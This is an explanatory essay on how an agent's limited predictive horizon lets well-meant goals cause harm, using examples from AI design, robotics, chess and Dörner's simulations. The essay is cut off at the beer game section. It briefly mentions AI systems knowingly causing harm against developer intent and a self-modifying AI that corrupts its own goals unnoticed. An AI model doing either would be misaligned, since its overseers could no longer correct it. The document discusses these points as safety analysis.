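# Predictive horizon: how limited foresight makes well-meant goals do harm

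## What a predictive horizon is

An agent's predictive horizon is how far ahead it works out the consequences of an action before taking it, and how much computation it uses to do so. An agent here means anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program, a robot, or the software that schedules a factory. AI safety researchers care about the length of this horizon because an agent can do serious harm without having a bad goal if the harm happens further ahead than it looked.

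The term in this sense goes back at least to Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document from the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In his example, an AI that regards injury to humans as bad is about to drop a refrigerator out of a third-story window. To avoid hitting somebody, the AI has to know that heavy objects fall and that blunt impacts hurt people, and it needs enough computing power and intelligence to put those facts together. It also has to treat the drop as an act that calls for more checking than, say, opening a bottle of Coke.

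Suppose the AI has all the knowledge and intelligence it needs, but gives the refrigerator only the brief attention it gives the bottle. It then drops the refrigerator, endangering anyone on the sidewalk. Its goal and its beliefs about gravity were fine, but it never worked out what those beliefs implied for its goal.

Yudkowsky's glossary entry gives the term two senses: how far into the future an event's consequences need projecting, and how much computing power the agent devotes to projecting them. The second is easy to overlook, but it matters even when harm comes quickly. A refrigerator falling from a third-story window lands in less than two seconds, yet an agent could follow one line of consequences for a whole year (the kitchen has more space, a new refrigerator arrives, the electricity bill goes down) and never compute who is standing on the pavement. Another agent could simulate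 the next three seconds in great detail and spot the pedestrian without predicting the electricity bill.

The entry also shifts from how much prediction an action requires to how much the agent does. The accident happens when the agent does less than the action requires, which is why Yudkowsky writes of "adequate" and "inadequate" predictive horizons and never gives a correct length. Opening the bottle requires very little prediction. Each decision has its own horizon, so one agent has many. Yudkowsky points out that decisions a system makes thousands of times a second must have very small horizons, because computing power is limited. He proposed layered checks to pick out the acts that need more thought.

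### Why an unforeseen harm carries no weight

The goal system that Yudkowsky describes shows most clearly why a good goal fails to protect the pedestrian. The agent values its final goal (which he calls a "supergoal") for its own sake, and everything else only as a means. An action is desirable only because the agent predicts that it leads to the final goal, and how desirable it is depends on how strong the prediction is.

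In his worked example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing A has 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If another event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E gets 83% of that difference, or 12.29. If the value of A changes, so does the value of E. Desirability moves only backward along predictions, from ends to means.

Written as a formula, the desirability D of an action a is the desirability of each world-state s that might result, times the probability of that state given the action, summed over all the states:

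D(a) = Σ P(s | a) × D(s)

So what an agent does depends on its model of reality as much as on its goal. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

In an example with invented numbers, getting rid of the refrigerator is worth 10 points, injuring a pedestrian subtracts 10,000, and there is a 2% chance of hitting one. An agent that projects the fall gets 10 − 200 = −190 and leaves the refrigerator where it is. An agent whose projection stops at the windowsill gets +10. If the designers make the penalty for injury a hundred times larger, or a million points, the full projection comes to −19,990, but the short one still comes to +10. Giving human safety more weight doesn't change the short projection because that weight multiplies the probability of injury, which the short projection doesn't include.

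This is the idealised version, and Yudkowsky expected a working mind to be much messier. An agent can follow general rules that guard against things it has not foreseen. For example, a traveller who always leaves for the airport half an hour early may never have considered twisting an ankle in the terminal, but the rule leaves time for it. The rule still gets its value from a prediction, the very general one that something will go wrong. A harm that the agent predicts neither specifically nor in this general way has no weight in its decisions.

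### Mistakes and wrong goals

Yudkowsky calls this kind of accident a non-malicious mistake. The agent fails to achieve its own final goal, even though the goal stays intact and the agent understands it correctly. Such mistakes can come from a short predictive horizon or from simple factual errors. He compares them all to putting on your shoes before your socks.

His glossary contains a test that I find handier than the definition would suggest.

 

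Harm comes from limited foresight when the agent would have recognised the outcome as a failure if it had pictured it beforehand. The refrigerator agent would put the refrigerator down if it foresaw the injured pedestrian, but an agent whose only goal is an empty kitchen would carry on. Someone watching from the street could not tell which agent was at the window.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), similarly distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from mistakes, in which a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the system did not know would follow. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out. Unlike that agent, the refrigerator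 agent has the facts but fails to combine them, so its case fits slightly awkwardly into a distinction based on knowledge, especially as the paper adopts what it calls a very expansive notion of knowing. The case is probably still a mistake in the paper's sense, because the agent never drew the conclusion that harm would follow.

Yudkowsky ranked non-malicious mistakes among the least terrifying failures an AI could have. He argued that an AI that still has the right goal will see a mistake as bad, trace its cause and fix it, so each mistake makes the next less likely. Mistakes also become rarer as intelligence grows. The power to do damage presumably grows with intelligence too, so by the time an AI is powerful enough to make large mistakes, it may no longer make them. He also expected observers to get plenty of warning, with perhaps a hundred innocent mistakes appearing before one that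 makes the AI unfriendly.

Shah and colleagues take much the same view. They judge that mistakes are significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, because no adversary is involved and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against errors that nobody is trying to hide. They use this judgement, which is not a measurement, to exclude mistakes from the scope of their paper. They also concede that severe harm from human error is rare partly because "severe" is such a high bar. The first remedy they list for mistakes is better capabilities.

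There is now some evidence on whether failures fade with capability, and it only partly supports the claim. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and split the resulting error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. Their main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when a model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its failures have no consistency.

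In the Qwen3 family of models, larger models made fewer errors, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. Across all the tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone does not explain this. When the researchers split answers to the same question at the median length, the longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but clearly less consistent. The researchers expect the failures of future systems to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

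This partly supports and partly weakens the 2001 claim. Errors become rarer, but they come and go, which makes them harder for an agent to trace and repair than a mistake it keeps making. The results don't measure predictive horizons, though. A planner that always gives the refrigerator too little thought will drop it every time. All of its error is bias, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but its objective is fine. The tasks, given to models from 2025, were mostly exam questions, coding problems with unit tests and questions about AI safety. The scores would not have included harm that appeared after a task was over.

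The weakest point of Yudkowsky's argument, as he recognized, is that an AI might become able to do real damage before it is intelligent enough to foresee that damage. He said that during this period the AI should take no potentially dangerous action in the real world, and should wait for hours, weeks or years until better software or hardware gives it the foresight it lacks. He argued that humans take risks because they compete with other humans who take risks, and that an AI can choose to be far more cautious. That was easier to believe in 2001 than it is now. Shah and colleagues worry that competitive pressure could lead to a race to the bottom on safety, and a developer in such a race would have little patience for a system that needs a year to think.

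An agent's intelligence is also only loosely linked to how much harm it can do, which depends a great deal on what people have connected it to. A mediocre program that controls a power grid can do more harm than a brilliant one that controls nothing. So in addition to better capabilities, Shah and colleagues recommend keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with separate safety shields, and deploying it in stages.

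The reassurance can also fail if a mistake changes the agent's goals. In Yudkowsky's nightmare scenario, a young, self-modifying AI makes an innocent error while rewriting itself and flattens its own goal system, and the programmers don't notice. The AI then has a wrong goal and no longer has any motive to correct it.

### The planning agent

Most formal work on foresight uses a simple model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system, called the agent, tries to maximise its total numerical reward over time. At each step the agent is in some state, which is a description of its situation, and takes an action. The action brings a reward and leads to a new state. The designer chooses a reward that they hope tracks their goal, but the two can differ.

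A planner is an agent that has a model of how actions change states, and tries out sequences of actions in the model before committing to any. Its planning depth, H, is the number of future steps that it adds up when it compares actions:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H

The planner's comparison leaves out rewards after step H, however large they are. A designer can partly correct for this with a leaf value, an estimate of the rewards after the last step examined, which the planner adds to the total.

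Searching to a greater depth takes more computation. With ten possible actions at every step, there are a thousand sequences of length three and ten billion of length ten. The predictive horizon also depends on what the agent's description of a state includes. If the description covers the kitchen but not the street, the agent will not foresee a pedestrian there at any value of H.

Some tasks have no natural end, and there an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. The usual solution is a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the reward once more for every step of delay:

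R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The lecture slides *The Reinforcement Learning Problem* describe values of the discount factor γ near 0 as shortsighted and values near 1 as farsighted. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), as the course notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes* show. This quantity is the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 it is 10, so the endless stream of rewards is worth as much as ten undiscounted steps. At γ = 0.99 it is 100.

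| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps later | 50 steps later | 100 steps later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The effective horizon is a rough measure, because rewards beyond it still count. With a constant reward, a bit more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it in both rows of the table. Planning depth, by contrast, is a strict cutoff, so step H counts in full and step H + 1 doesn't count at all.

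Both quantities are measured in steps, not hours. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is under two minutes for an agent that acts once a second and more than three months for one that acts once a day.

### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

People call an agent short-sighted both when it foresees little and when it gives little weight to later outcomes. The predictive horizon is how far, and how fully, the agent projects consequences. The goal horizon is how far into the future outcomes count toward the agent's goal. The harm delay is the time between an action and when the harm it causes first appears. Planning depth limits the predictive horizon. The discount factor belongs to the goal horizon, since it sets how much a later reward is worth to the agent even when the agent foresees it perfectly.

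An agent's goal can extend well past anything the agent can foresee. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, had the goal of winning the game, and a win might be dozens of moves away. Yudkowsky remarks that even a billion moves a second is not nearly enough to follow every position to a known win or loss. If each position allows about 30 moves, then at that speed it takes about a week to look at every sequence of ten moves, counting both players' moves, and almost 17 years to look at every sequence of twelve. Chess programs search deeper than this by skipping unpromising lines, but they still don't reach the end of the game. Deep Blue therefore counted pieces and assessed strategic features of the board. These have no intrinsic value in chess, but they served as a leaf value, a stand-in for the part of the game that the search could not reach.

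The opposite case is an agent that foresees a harm and gives it no weight. Suppose a tenant farmer's lease ends after the next harvest, and he cares only about his own income from the land. He knows that planting a certain crop now will ruin the soil by the third year. He plants it anyway, because his predictive horizon is at least three years but his goal horizon is only one year. A planner with γ = 0.9 behaves in much the same way. Even if it foresees with certainty a loss of 1,000 points a hundred steps away, it counts that loss as less than 0.03 of a point.

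More computing power would improve Deep Blue's chess, but it wouldn't help the soil, because the farmer already knows what will happen. A longer lease would change the farmer's decision. It therefore matters whether the predictive horizon or the goal horizon is short. For the same reason, deliberately shortening an agent's goal horizon, as some researchers suggest for safety, is different from building an agent that predicts badly.

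The harm delay is mostly a fact about the world. It is under two seconds for the refrigerator and three years for the soil. An agent can learn from a harm only after it appears, so the longer the delay, the less we can rely on agents learning from their mistakes. If an agent makes the same choice every day and the harm delay is five years, it will have made that choice about 1,800 times before it sees the first sign that anything is wrong.

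## Why a short-sighted planner chooses harmful actions

When a planner with depth H compares two actions, A and B, only the differences between their rewards up to step H matter:

(A₁ − B₁) + (A₂ − B₂) + … + (A_H − B_H)

If the total is above zero, the planner takes A, even if B's rewards after step H are far better. The planner therefore favours actions whose benefits come early and whose harms come late.

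### Two wells

Suppose an agent wants the people of a village to have water, and its reward is the number of units they get each year. It will only ever have enough money to drill one well. A shallow well would give 3 units a year forever. A deep well would give 5 units a year for four years and then nothing. The agent's model of both wells is exactly right.

Over H years, the shallow well gives 3H units. The deep well gives 5H units if H is four or less, and 20 units if H is greater.

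| Planning depth H | Shallow well | Deep well | Agent drills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 3 | 5 | deep |
| 4 years | 12 | 20 | deep |
| 5 years | 15 | 20 | deep |
| 6 years | 18 | 20 | deep |
| 7 years | 21 | 20 | shallow |
| 20 years | 60 | 20 | shallow |

Up to H = 4, the agent's projection ends before the deep well runs dry. At H = 5 and H = 6, the projection includes the failure, but the agent still drills the deep well. After four years the deep well is 8 units ahead, and each dry year reduces that lead by only 3, so the projection must include three dry years before the shallow well has the higher total. The agent therefore needs a horizon of seven years to choose the shallow well, even though the harm delay is only four.

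More generally, suppose the tempting option gives d units a year for m years and the lasting option gives s units a year for ever. The planner picks the lasting option only if sH is greater than dm, which means

H > m × d/s

The horizon has to exceed the harm delay multiplied by the ratio of the two yields, which here is 4 × 5/3, or about 6.7 years. If the deep well gave 30 units a year, the agent would need to look more than 40 years ahead, even though the well would still fail after four. A planner therefore has to look past the first sign of harm, and the bigger the early benefit, the further past it has to look.

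An agent with unlimited foresight can make the same choice if it discounts future rewards. With a discount factor γ, the shallow well is worth 3/(1−γ) and the deep well 5(1−γ⁴)/(1−γ). The agent chooses the deep well when 5(1−γ⁴) is greater than 3, or when γ is below about 0.795. At γ = 0.75, the deep well is worth 13.7 and the shallow one 12. At γ = 0.9, the deep well is worth 17.2 and the shallow one 30.

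At the threshold, the effective horizon is only about 4.9 years. The undiscounted planner needs seven, because it ignores the years of water beyond its horizon, while the discounting agent gives some weight to every later year. A leaf value for those years would let the undiscounted planner count them too. Like the farmer with the short lease, the agent with γ = 0.75 foresees the harm but drills the deep well because its goal horizon is short.

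### Points of no return

Unlike the agent with the wells, which decides only once, a car's controller decides many times a second. It can therefore correct a plan that turns out badly, but only while there is still room to stop.

Suppose the controller projects the car's path for the next T seconds at its present speed, and brakes fully if the car would hit an obstacle. *SAFER* (2022) describes a similar robot controller, which applies maximum braking if the robot's path would hit something within a set time. If that path is clear, the controller checks a longer one, and a learned policy makes a gentler correction if there is an obstacle further off.

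A car moving at speed v, with braking deceleration a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The projection covers a distance of vT. The car therefore stops in time only if vT is at least v²/(2a), or

T ≥ v/(2a)

The car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when braking at 5 m/s², so T must be at least 2 seconds. With T = 1, the controller starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 20), or about 14 metres per second (50 km/h).

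Once the car is within 40 metres of the obstacle, it can no longer avoid hitting it. The car drives on at full speed for another second past that point while its projection still shows an empty road. The controller responds correctly when the obstacle appears in the projection, but by then it is a second too late.

The T required also depends on the situation. A controller with T = 2 is safe at 20 metres per second, but at 30 it needs 3 seconds, and with only 2 it hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second. A wet road that halves the braking force doubles the T required. A designer who tested the controller only on a dry road at 20 metres per second would have missed both problems.

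In robotics, a state beyond the point of no return is called an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable Collision States* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows. The definition includes only paths the robot can physically follow, so it excludes stopping instantly from 50 miles an hour. A car 30 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second is in such a state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. If it were moving at 10 metres per second, it could stop in 10 metres and avoid the collision.

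Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, derives three requirements from this idea. A robot should take account of its own dynamics, of how the objects around it will move, and of an infinite stretch of time, or at least the time it needs to reach a safe goal. The third requirement sounds excessive, and in a static scene it is. There the robot only needs to look as far ahead as its stopping time, v/a, because once it is at rest it can't run into anything. For the car this is 4 seconds. (It is twice the T above because a braking car takes twice as long to cover the same 40 metres as a car that keeps its speed.)

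Moving objects change this. If something is coming towards the car at speed w and will not give way, stopping isn't enough. The car has to reverse until it is backing away at the same speed, and the distance it needs is

(v + w)²/(2a)

With an object approaching at 10 metres per second, that distance is 90 metres instead of 40. If the gap is 85 metres and the car brakes as hard as it can, it stops after 4 seconds with the object still 5 metres away. A planner with a 4-second horizon would find no collision and approve. But even if the car then reverses as hard as it can, the object hits it about 0.6 seconds later. A longer horizon would detect this collision, but Fraichard points out that a collision can lie arbitrarily far in the future, so no finite horizon guarantees safety among moving objects.

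He then checked several robots that had already worked among the public, including museum tour guides in Germany, Switzerland, France and the United States and an automated wheelchair tested in the main station at Ulm. All of them violated at least one of the three requirements. For example, the tour guides treated moving people as if they were standing still. Yet the robots had run for long periods in crowds without any noticeable collision problem. Fraichard's explanation, which he admits is provocative, is that the people avoided the robots, and that there might have been collisions if the people had been blind. He offers no data for this, but it is a good reason not to take a clean record as proof of adequate foresight, since other agents with longer horizons may have prevented the collisions.

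Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard (2009), in *Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Schemes for Dynamic Environments*, tested how much the horizon matters in a small simulated experiment. They placed a robot in a closed square, 100 metres on a side, with 23 discs moving around it at up to 10 metres per second. They compared three collision-avoidance schemes, giving each one the discs' exact movements for the next 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Beyond that, the robot's model had the discs moving in straight lines at constant speed. Each scheme had five two-minute runs per setting.

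| Scheme | How far it looks | Average collisions, 1 s of knowledge | 3 s | 5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-varying dynamic window | its own braking time | 9.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Non-linear velocity obstacles | to the end of the exact knowledge | 8.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Avoidance of inevitable collision states | without limit | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

All three schemes had fewer collisions when given more information about the future. The first improved little when its foresight went from 3 to 5 seconds, which fits its design, since it ignores whatever happens after the moment it could have stopped. The differences between the schemes are harder to interpret. Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard acknowledge that the third scheme also has a better way of finding a safe manoeuvre when one exists, so its lead isn't all due to foresight. They were also testing a scheme of their own, with five runs per setting.

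Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) note in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that the designer of a reinforcement learning system chooses its horizon, or how far ahead it plans, often without precedent. They imagine a self-driving car that has learned with too short a horizon and slams on the brakes just before every stop sign. It never runs a sign, but it wears out its brakes and makes other drivers react defensively, which may make the road less safe.

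### The horizon effect in chess

In the examples so far, a short horizon hides a harm from the planner. It can also make the planner spend resources on keeping the harm beyond that horizon. Berliner (1973) called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*.

The chess programs of the time looked ahead a set number of half-moves (one move by one player), then scored the position mainly by counting pieces. To avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange, they followed any captures a little further before scoring. As Berliner (1974) explained in *Chess as Problem Solving*, anything the score missed at that point could not affect the program's choice of move. Other researchers had reported odd moves of this kind since 1952, but according to Berliner nobody had properly catalogued the causes.

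His best-known example is a position in which White is about to lose a bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells it and notes that any human player sees at once that Black's pawns will win the piece. The bishop can retreat one square, but then a black pawn advances and traps it. The program looks three half-moves ahead, and the search goes like this:

- White retreats the bishop, Black advances the pawn, and White plays anything. The program follows the captures from there and finds that it loses the bishop.
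- White pushes a pawn of its own to attack a knight, Black takes that pawn, and White retreats the bishop. The three half-moves are used up. The black pawn's advance would come next, but it isn't a capture, so the program doesn't look at it. It scores the position as one in which it has lost a pawn and saved the bishop.

The program therefore gives up the pawn. On the next turn the threat is still there, and Berliner expects the program to give up a rook for a bishop to push the loss beyond its search depth again. A pawn is usually worth 1 point, a bishop 3 and a rook 5, so White loses 3 points by delaying. It then loses the bishop anyway, for a total of 6 points instead of the 3 it would have lost by giving up the bishop at the start. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

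Any planner with a limited horizon scores a move that pushes a loss past that horizon as if the move had prevented the loss. It will therefore accept a sacrifice almost as large as the loss just to delay it. Because it plans afresh on every turn, it may make another such sacrifice each time the loss comes back into view. Each sacrifice looks worthwhile on its own, but there is no limit on the total. A borrower who looks only one month ahead loses money in the same way by paying a fee every month to put off a debt.

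Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a benefit too early because its search doesn't reach a better version. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion, and two quiet bishop moves would guarantee that it becomes a queen. A program looking three half-moves ahead pushes the pawn at once. This wins a knight in exchange for the pawn, but White must then checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is laborious. This is similar to the deep well, where the planner chooses a gain inside the horizon over a larger one mostly outside it.

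Looking further ahead does not cure the problem, because a deeper search still has an end and the program will still favour a delaying manoeuvre that is long enough to reach past it. Programmers had tried extending the most promising line by two half-moves to check that the threat had gone. Berliner found that this worked for threats that took one move to carry out but failed for threats that took two. He concluded that shifting the horizon could not cure the problem, and he argued that programs built this way would never reach master level. The second claim was too pessimistic, since Deep Blue worked in much the same way and beat a world champion.

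### When replanning helps

The chess program, the car and most robots use replanning, also called receding-horizon control. They plan H steps ahead, take only the first action, and plan again from the new situation. This gives a short-sighted agent new chances to notice what it missed.

Replanning is sometimes enough to remove the harm altogether. Suppose the agent in the wells example could switch between the wells at the start of any year at no cost. With a one-year horizon, it would use the deep well for four years and the shallow one from then on. The village would get 5 units a year and then 3 a year forever, which is better than either well alone. In the original example, the short horizon does harm because the agent can't change its choice once it has drilled. It drills four years before anybody goes short of water, and when it replans in year five, it has no money left.

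Replanning prevents the harm if the agent foresees it while some action can still prevent it. The horizon therefore only has to cover the time between the point of no return and the harm, which can be much shorter than the harm delay. A driver who would crash an hour into a trip needs only enough foresight to see the obstacle in time to stop, not a full hour's. Replanning doesn't help the chess program in Berliner's example, because by the time it foresees the loss of the bishop, the bishop can't be saved, and each new plan only finds another way to delay the loss.

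A designer can sometimes guarantee that a replanning agent never passes a point of no return. *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013) proves this for vehicles crossing an intersection. Suppose a vehicle can currently brake to a stop without hitting anything that has priority over it. Before it moves forward, its planner checks the path it would follow if it took one short step and then braked fully. If the whole path is clear, the vehicle takes the step and can still brake safely afterward. If not, it can still follow the braking path that the planner has already checked. The vehicle can therefore always stop safely, although its planner never works out the whole crossing in advance.

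This works because a vehicle that has stopped and given way is safe. The planner only has to keep that fallback open, rather than foresee everything that might go wrong. Safety is much harder to guarantee where no such fallback exists. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* approximates the set of states from which a robot can stay safe, and it reports that most earlier approximations of the unsafe states were either overly conservative or gave no proper guarantee. Its own method achieves safety for unlimited time only in two special cases. For the agent with the wells, the equivalent of braking would be to reserve enough money for a second well.

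### Endless postponement

Replanning can also cause a failure by itself, even without an irreversible action or an unforeseen harm. In another invented example, a village grain store holds one unit in the first year and grows by one unit every year. An agent can hand out the whole store once. Its reward is the amount that people receive, and it does not discount future rewards.

With H = 3, the agent in year one can see that it could hand out 1 unit now, 2 next year or 3 the year after, so it plans to wait until year three. In year two it can see as far as year four, when the store will hold 4 units, so it plans to wait until then. In year three it plans to wait until year five. The agent never feeds anyone because it always plans to do so in the last year it can see.

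The same thing happens with any H of 2 or more. An agent with H = 100 has a bigger plan but delivers just as little. An agent with H = 1 hands out its single unit in the first year, and so does more good than any of the others. The agents with longer horizons forecast the grain correctly, since there will be 4 units in year four, but they wrongly assume that they will still want to carry out today's plan when the time comes.

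Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example with the same structure but with rewards that never exceed 1, so the failure doesn't depend on a store that grows without limit. At each step their agent can either stop and collect a reward or carry on. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next carries on at the first step, planning to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it carries on again, because it could collect 3/4 at the third. It keeps postponing in this way and never collects a reward, which they describe as the worst behaviour this kind of inconsistency can cause.

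An agent's way of weighting the future is time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the plan that is best now stays best later. This provably holds only if the relative weights of any two future dates never change as time passes. A moving horizon changes these weights. An agent with a two-year horizon (H = 2) counts only the current year and the next, so it gives year three no weight in year one and full weight in year two. It then revises its plan to take year three into account.

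(They describe this agent as one that cares about only the next H steps. A planner that cares about everything but can see only H steps adds up the same numbers, and so it makes the same choices.)

One way to keep the weights consistent is to set a fixed end date. If the grain agent counts everything up to year ten and nothing after it, then in year one it plans to hand out 10 units in year ten, and when year ten comes it does. But Lattimore and Hutter point out that the designer has to know the agent's lifetime beforehand. The other way is to use an ordinary discount factor. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that this is the only consistent rule among those that depend only on how far away a reward is. With γ = 0.9, the grain agent waits while 0.9 times next year's store is larger than this year's. At 9 units, waiting and handing out are worth the same, so the agent hands out 9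 or 10 units.

People often break the rule. Lattimore and Hutter mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) applies the same idea to a smoker who can quit with some difficulty, or keep smoking and die painfully. At every moment the best plan is to quit a little later, so the smoker never quits.

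More computing power does not solve this problem. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computation, can work out the consequences of every available action, but its definition still has to specify how far ahead rewards count. If only rewards in the next H steps from the present counted, AIXI too would leave the grain in the store.

An agent could also allow for its own changes of mind. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and look for a policy that none of the later players would gain by abandoning. Their two-step example has exactly two such policies, one in which the agent stops at odd-numbered steps and one in which it stops at even-numbered steps. Under the second, the agent carries on at the first step because it correctly predicts that it will stop at the next one, and it collects 2/3. Under the first, it collects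 only 1/2, and the theory does not determine which policy the players would settle on. Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to use consistent weights in the first place.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Many working planners discount and cut off their search at a fixed depth, which makes them slightly inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such small inconsistencies can cause only small losses, so the cut-off does little damage if it is deep enough. They also note that chess-style programs routinely use a moving horizon and seldom seem to postpone anything forever, presumably because few games keep offering larger rewards for waiting. Charitable work is more exposed to the problem. A foundation whose endowment earns interest can do a little more good each year it waits, so if it plans over a moving ten-year window with no discount, it will keep postponing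 the spending to year ten.

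## Experiments and policies in which short-sighted help did harm

The agent in the wells example has an exactly correct model of both wells, so its mistake in drilling the deep one can only come from how it considers the future. People who run a region, a brewery or a bank have no such model. If their help later does harm, they may have lacked a fact they needed, or they may, like the refrigerator agent, have had the facts but never worked out their consequences.

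The American sociologist Robert Merton separated these possibilities in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He listed five causes:

- Ignorance: people don't have the knowledge they would need to foresee the result.
- Error: they misjudge the situation, for example by assuming that whatever worked before will work again, or by considering only part of the problem.
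- The "imperious immediacy of interest": they want the immediate result so much that they don't consider any others.
- Basic values: they think the act is right in itself, so they don't ask what will follow from it.
- Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes the behaviour that it was about.

Ignorance means a person lacks the information to foresee a harm, whereas immediate interest and basic values keep a person from attending to something they could have worked out. Error can involve either problem. More information helps with the first problem but does little for the second, so an experimenter can try to tell them apart by supplying the missing information and seeing whether the harm goes away.

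### Famine in Tanaland and dry wells in Moro

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner put volunteers in charge of computer-simulated places. One was Tanaland, a fictional region in Africa. As *The Logic of Failure* describes it, players had dictatorial powers and were asked to improve the people's wellbeing. They could review and change their policies six times over ten simulated years.

They mostly did what an aid agency might do. They raised the food supply with artificial fertiliser and improved medical care. More children were born, fewer people died and life expectancy rose. The first three sessions went well. Then famine broke out, typically in month 88, more than seven years after the start.

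Dörner's explanation was that the food supply had grown in a straight line while the population had grown exponentially. An invented example, with growth much faster than any real village's, shows why the resulting shortage is hard to foresee. The village starts with 1,000 people and food for 1,300. The population grows by 10% a year, and better farming adds food for another 100 people a year.

| Year | People | Food for | Surplus |
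| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,210 | 1,500 | 290 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 1,600 | 269 |
| 6 | 1,772 | 1,900 | 128 |
| 7 | 1,949 | 2,000 | 51 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 2,100 | −44 |

A player who reviews the figures after three years finds plenty of food, but the surplus runs out in less than five more years. It fell by 21 in the past year, and at that rate it would have lasted almost 13. By year eight the population is growing by more than 200 people a year and the food supply by only enough for 100, so a player who waits until people go hungry faces a shortage of 44 rations that is growing by more than 100 a year.

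Dörner's other well-known simulation, Moro, is closer to the two wells. It simulates a tribe in the Sahel, as Dörner and Güss make clear in a later study. According to Funke, the player takes the role of an engineer in a Third World country. Dörner (1990), however, introduces Moro as a real catastrophe in a region of Burkina Faso, where a development project sank deep wells for semi-nomadic herders to increase the water supply and improve the pasture.

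More water allows the herders to keep more cattle. So does controlling the tsetse fly, which spreads a disease that kills cattle. The larger herds strip the pasture, and the wells draw groundwater faster than rain replaces it. When water or grass runs short, the obvious remedy is another well, which helps for a while but drains the groundwater even faster. Unlike the agent with the wells, the engineer in Moro can replan, but uses each new plan to delay the shortage a little, much as Berliner's chess program gave up one piece after another.

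In an example from *notes on the logic of failure* (2016), a reader's summary of Dörner's book, a planner sets out to stop insects from eating crops. The planner also wants the local ecosystem to survive, but it is healthy at the start, so it's easy to leave out when comparing options. Looking further ahead wouldn't help if the planner never checked the ecosystem.

Ignorance, one of Merton's causes, explains some of the harm, because the players didn't know the equations inside the program. But they could see births rising years before the famine, and could have asked how many people there would be to feed. Their failure to ask was due to another of his causes, either error or too much interest in the next improvement. The simulations don't separate these causes cleanly, since nobody gave one group of players the equations and compared them with the rest.

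Players who succeeded in Dörner's simulations tended to ask why things were happening and to test their guesses before relying on them. But a good score doesn't by itself prove that a player foresaw more. Bakken (1989) points out in *Learning in Dynamic Simulation Games* that in some earlier studies, performance was unrelated to understanding.

Some players responded to failure by changing their idea of success. One rationalisation in the notes on Dörner's book is that the famine is desirable because it will correct the population imbalance. This complicates Yudkowsky's argument that an agent with the right goal will recognise and repair its mistakes, because a player who starts out wanting to help people and ends up approving of their starvation no longer sees the famine as a mistake.

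Dörner's simulations are evidence about how people plan in a world with delays and interacting parts. They can't show that wells or medicine cause famine in the Sahel, or how often real projects fail like this, because the famine depends on how Dörner wrote the program. A different program might have allowed farming to keep up. Real officials also have colleagues, local herders and newspapers to warn them, though they rarely have dictatorial powers to act on the warnings.

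People in these simulated worlds also make mistakes that don't come from short foresight. Dörner and Güss observed people working on three simulations (Moro, a chocolate company and a wildfire) and sorted their mistakes into 24 kinds.

### Forgotten orders in the beer game

The beer distribution game allows a more precise measurement because the experimenter knows exactly what information each player had. MIT teachers had used the game for almost three decades when *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analysed how people play it.

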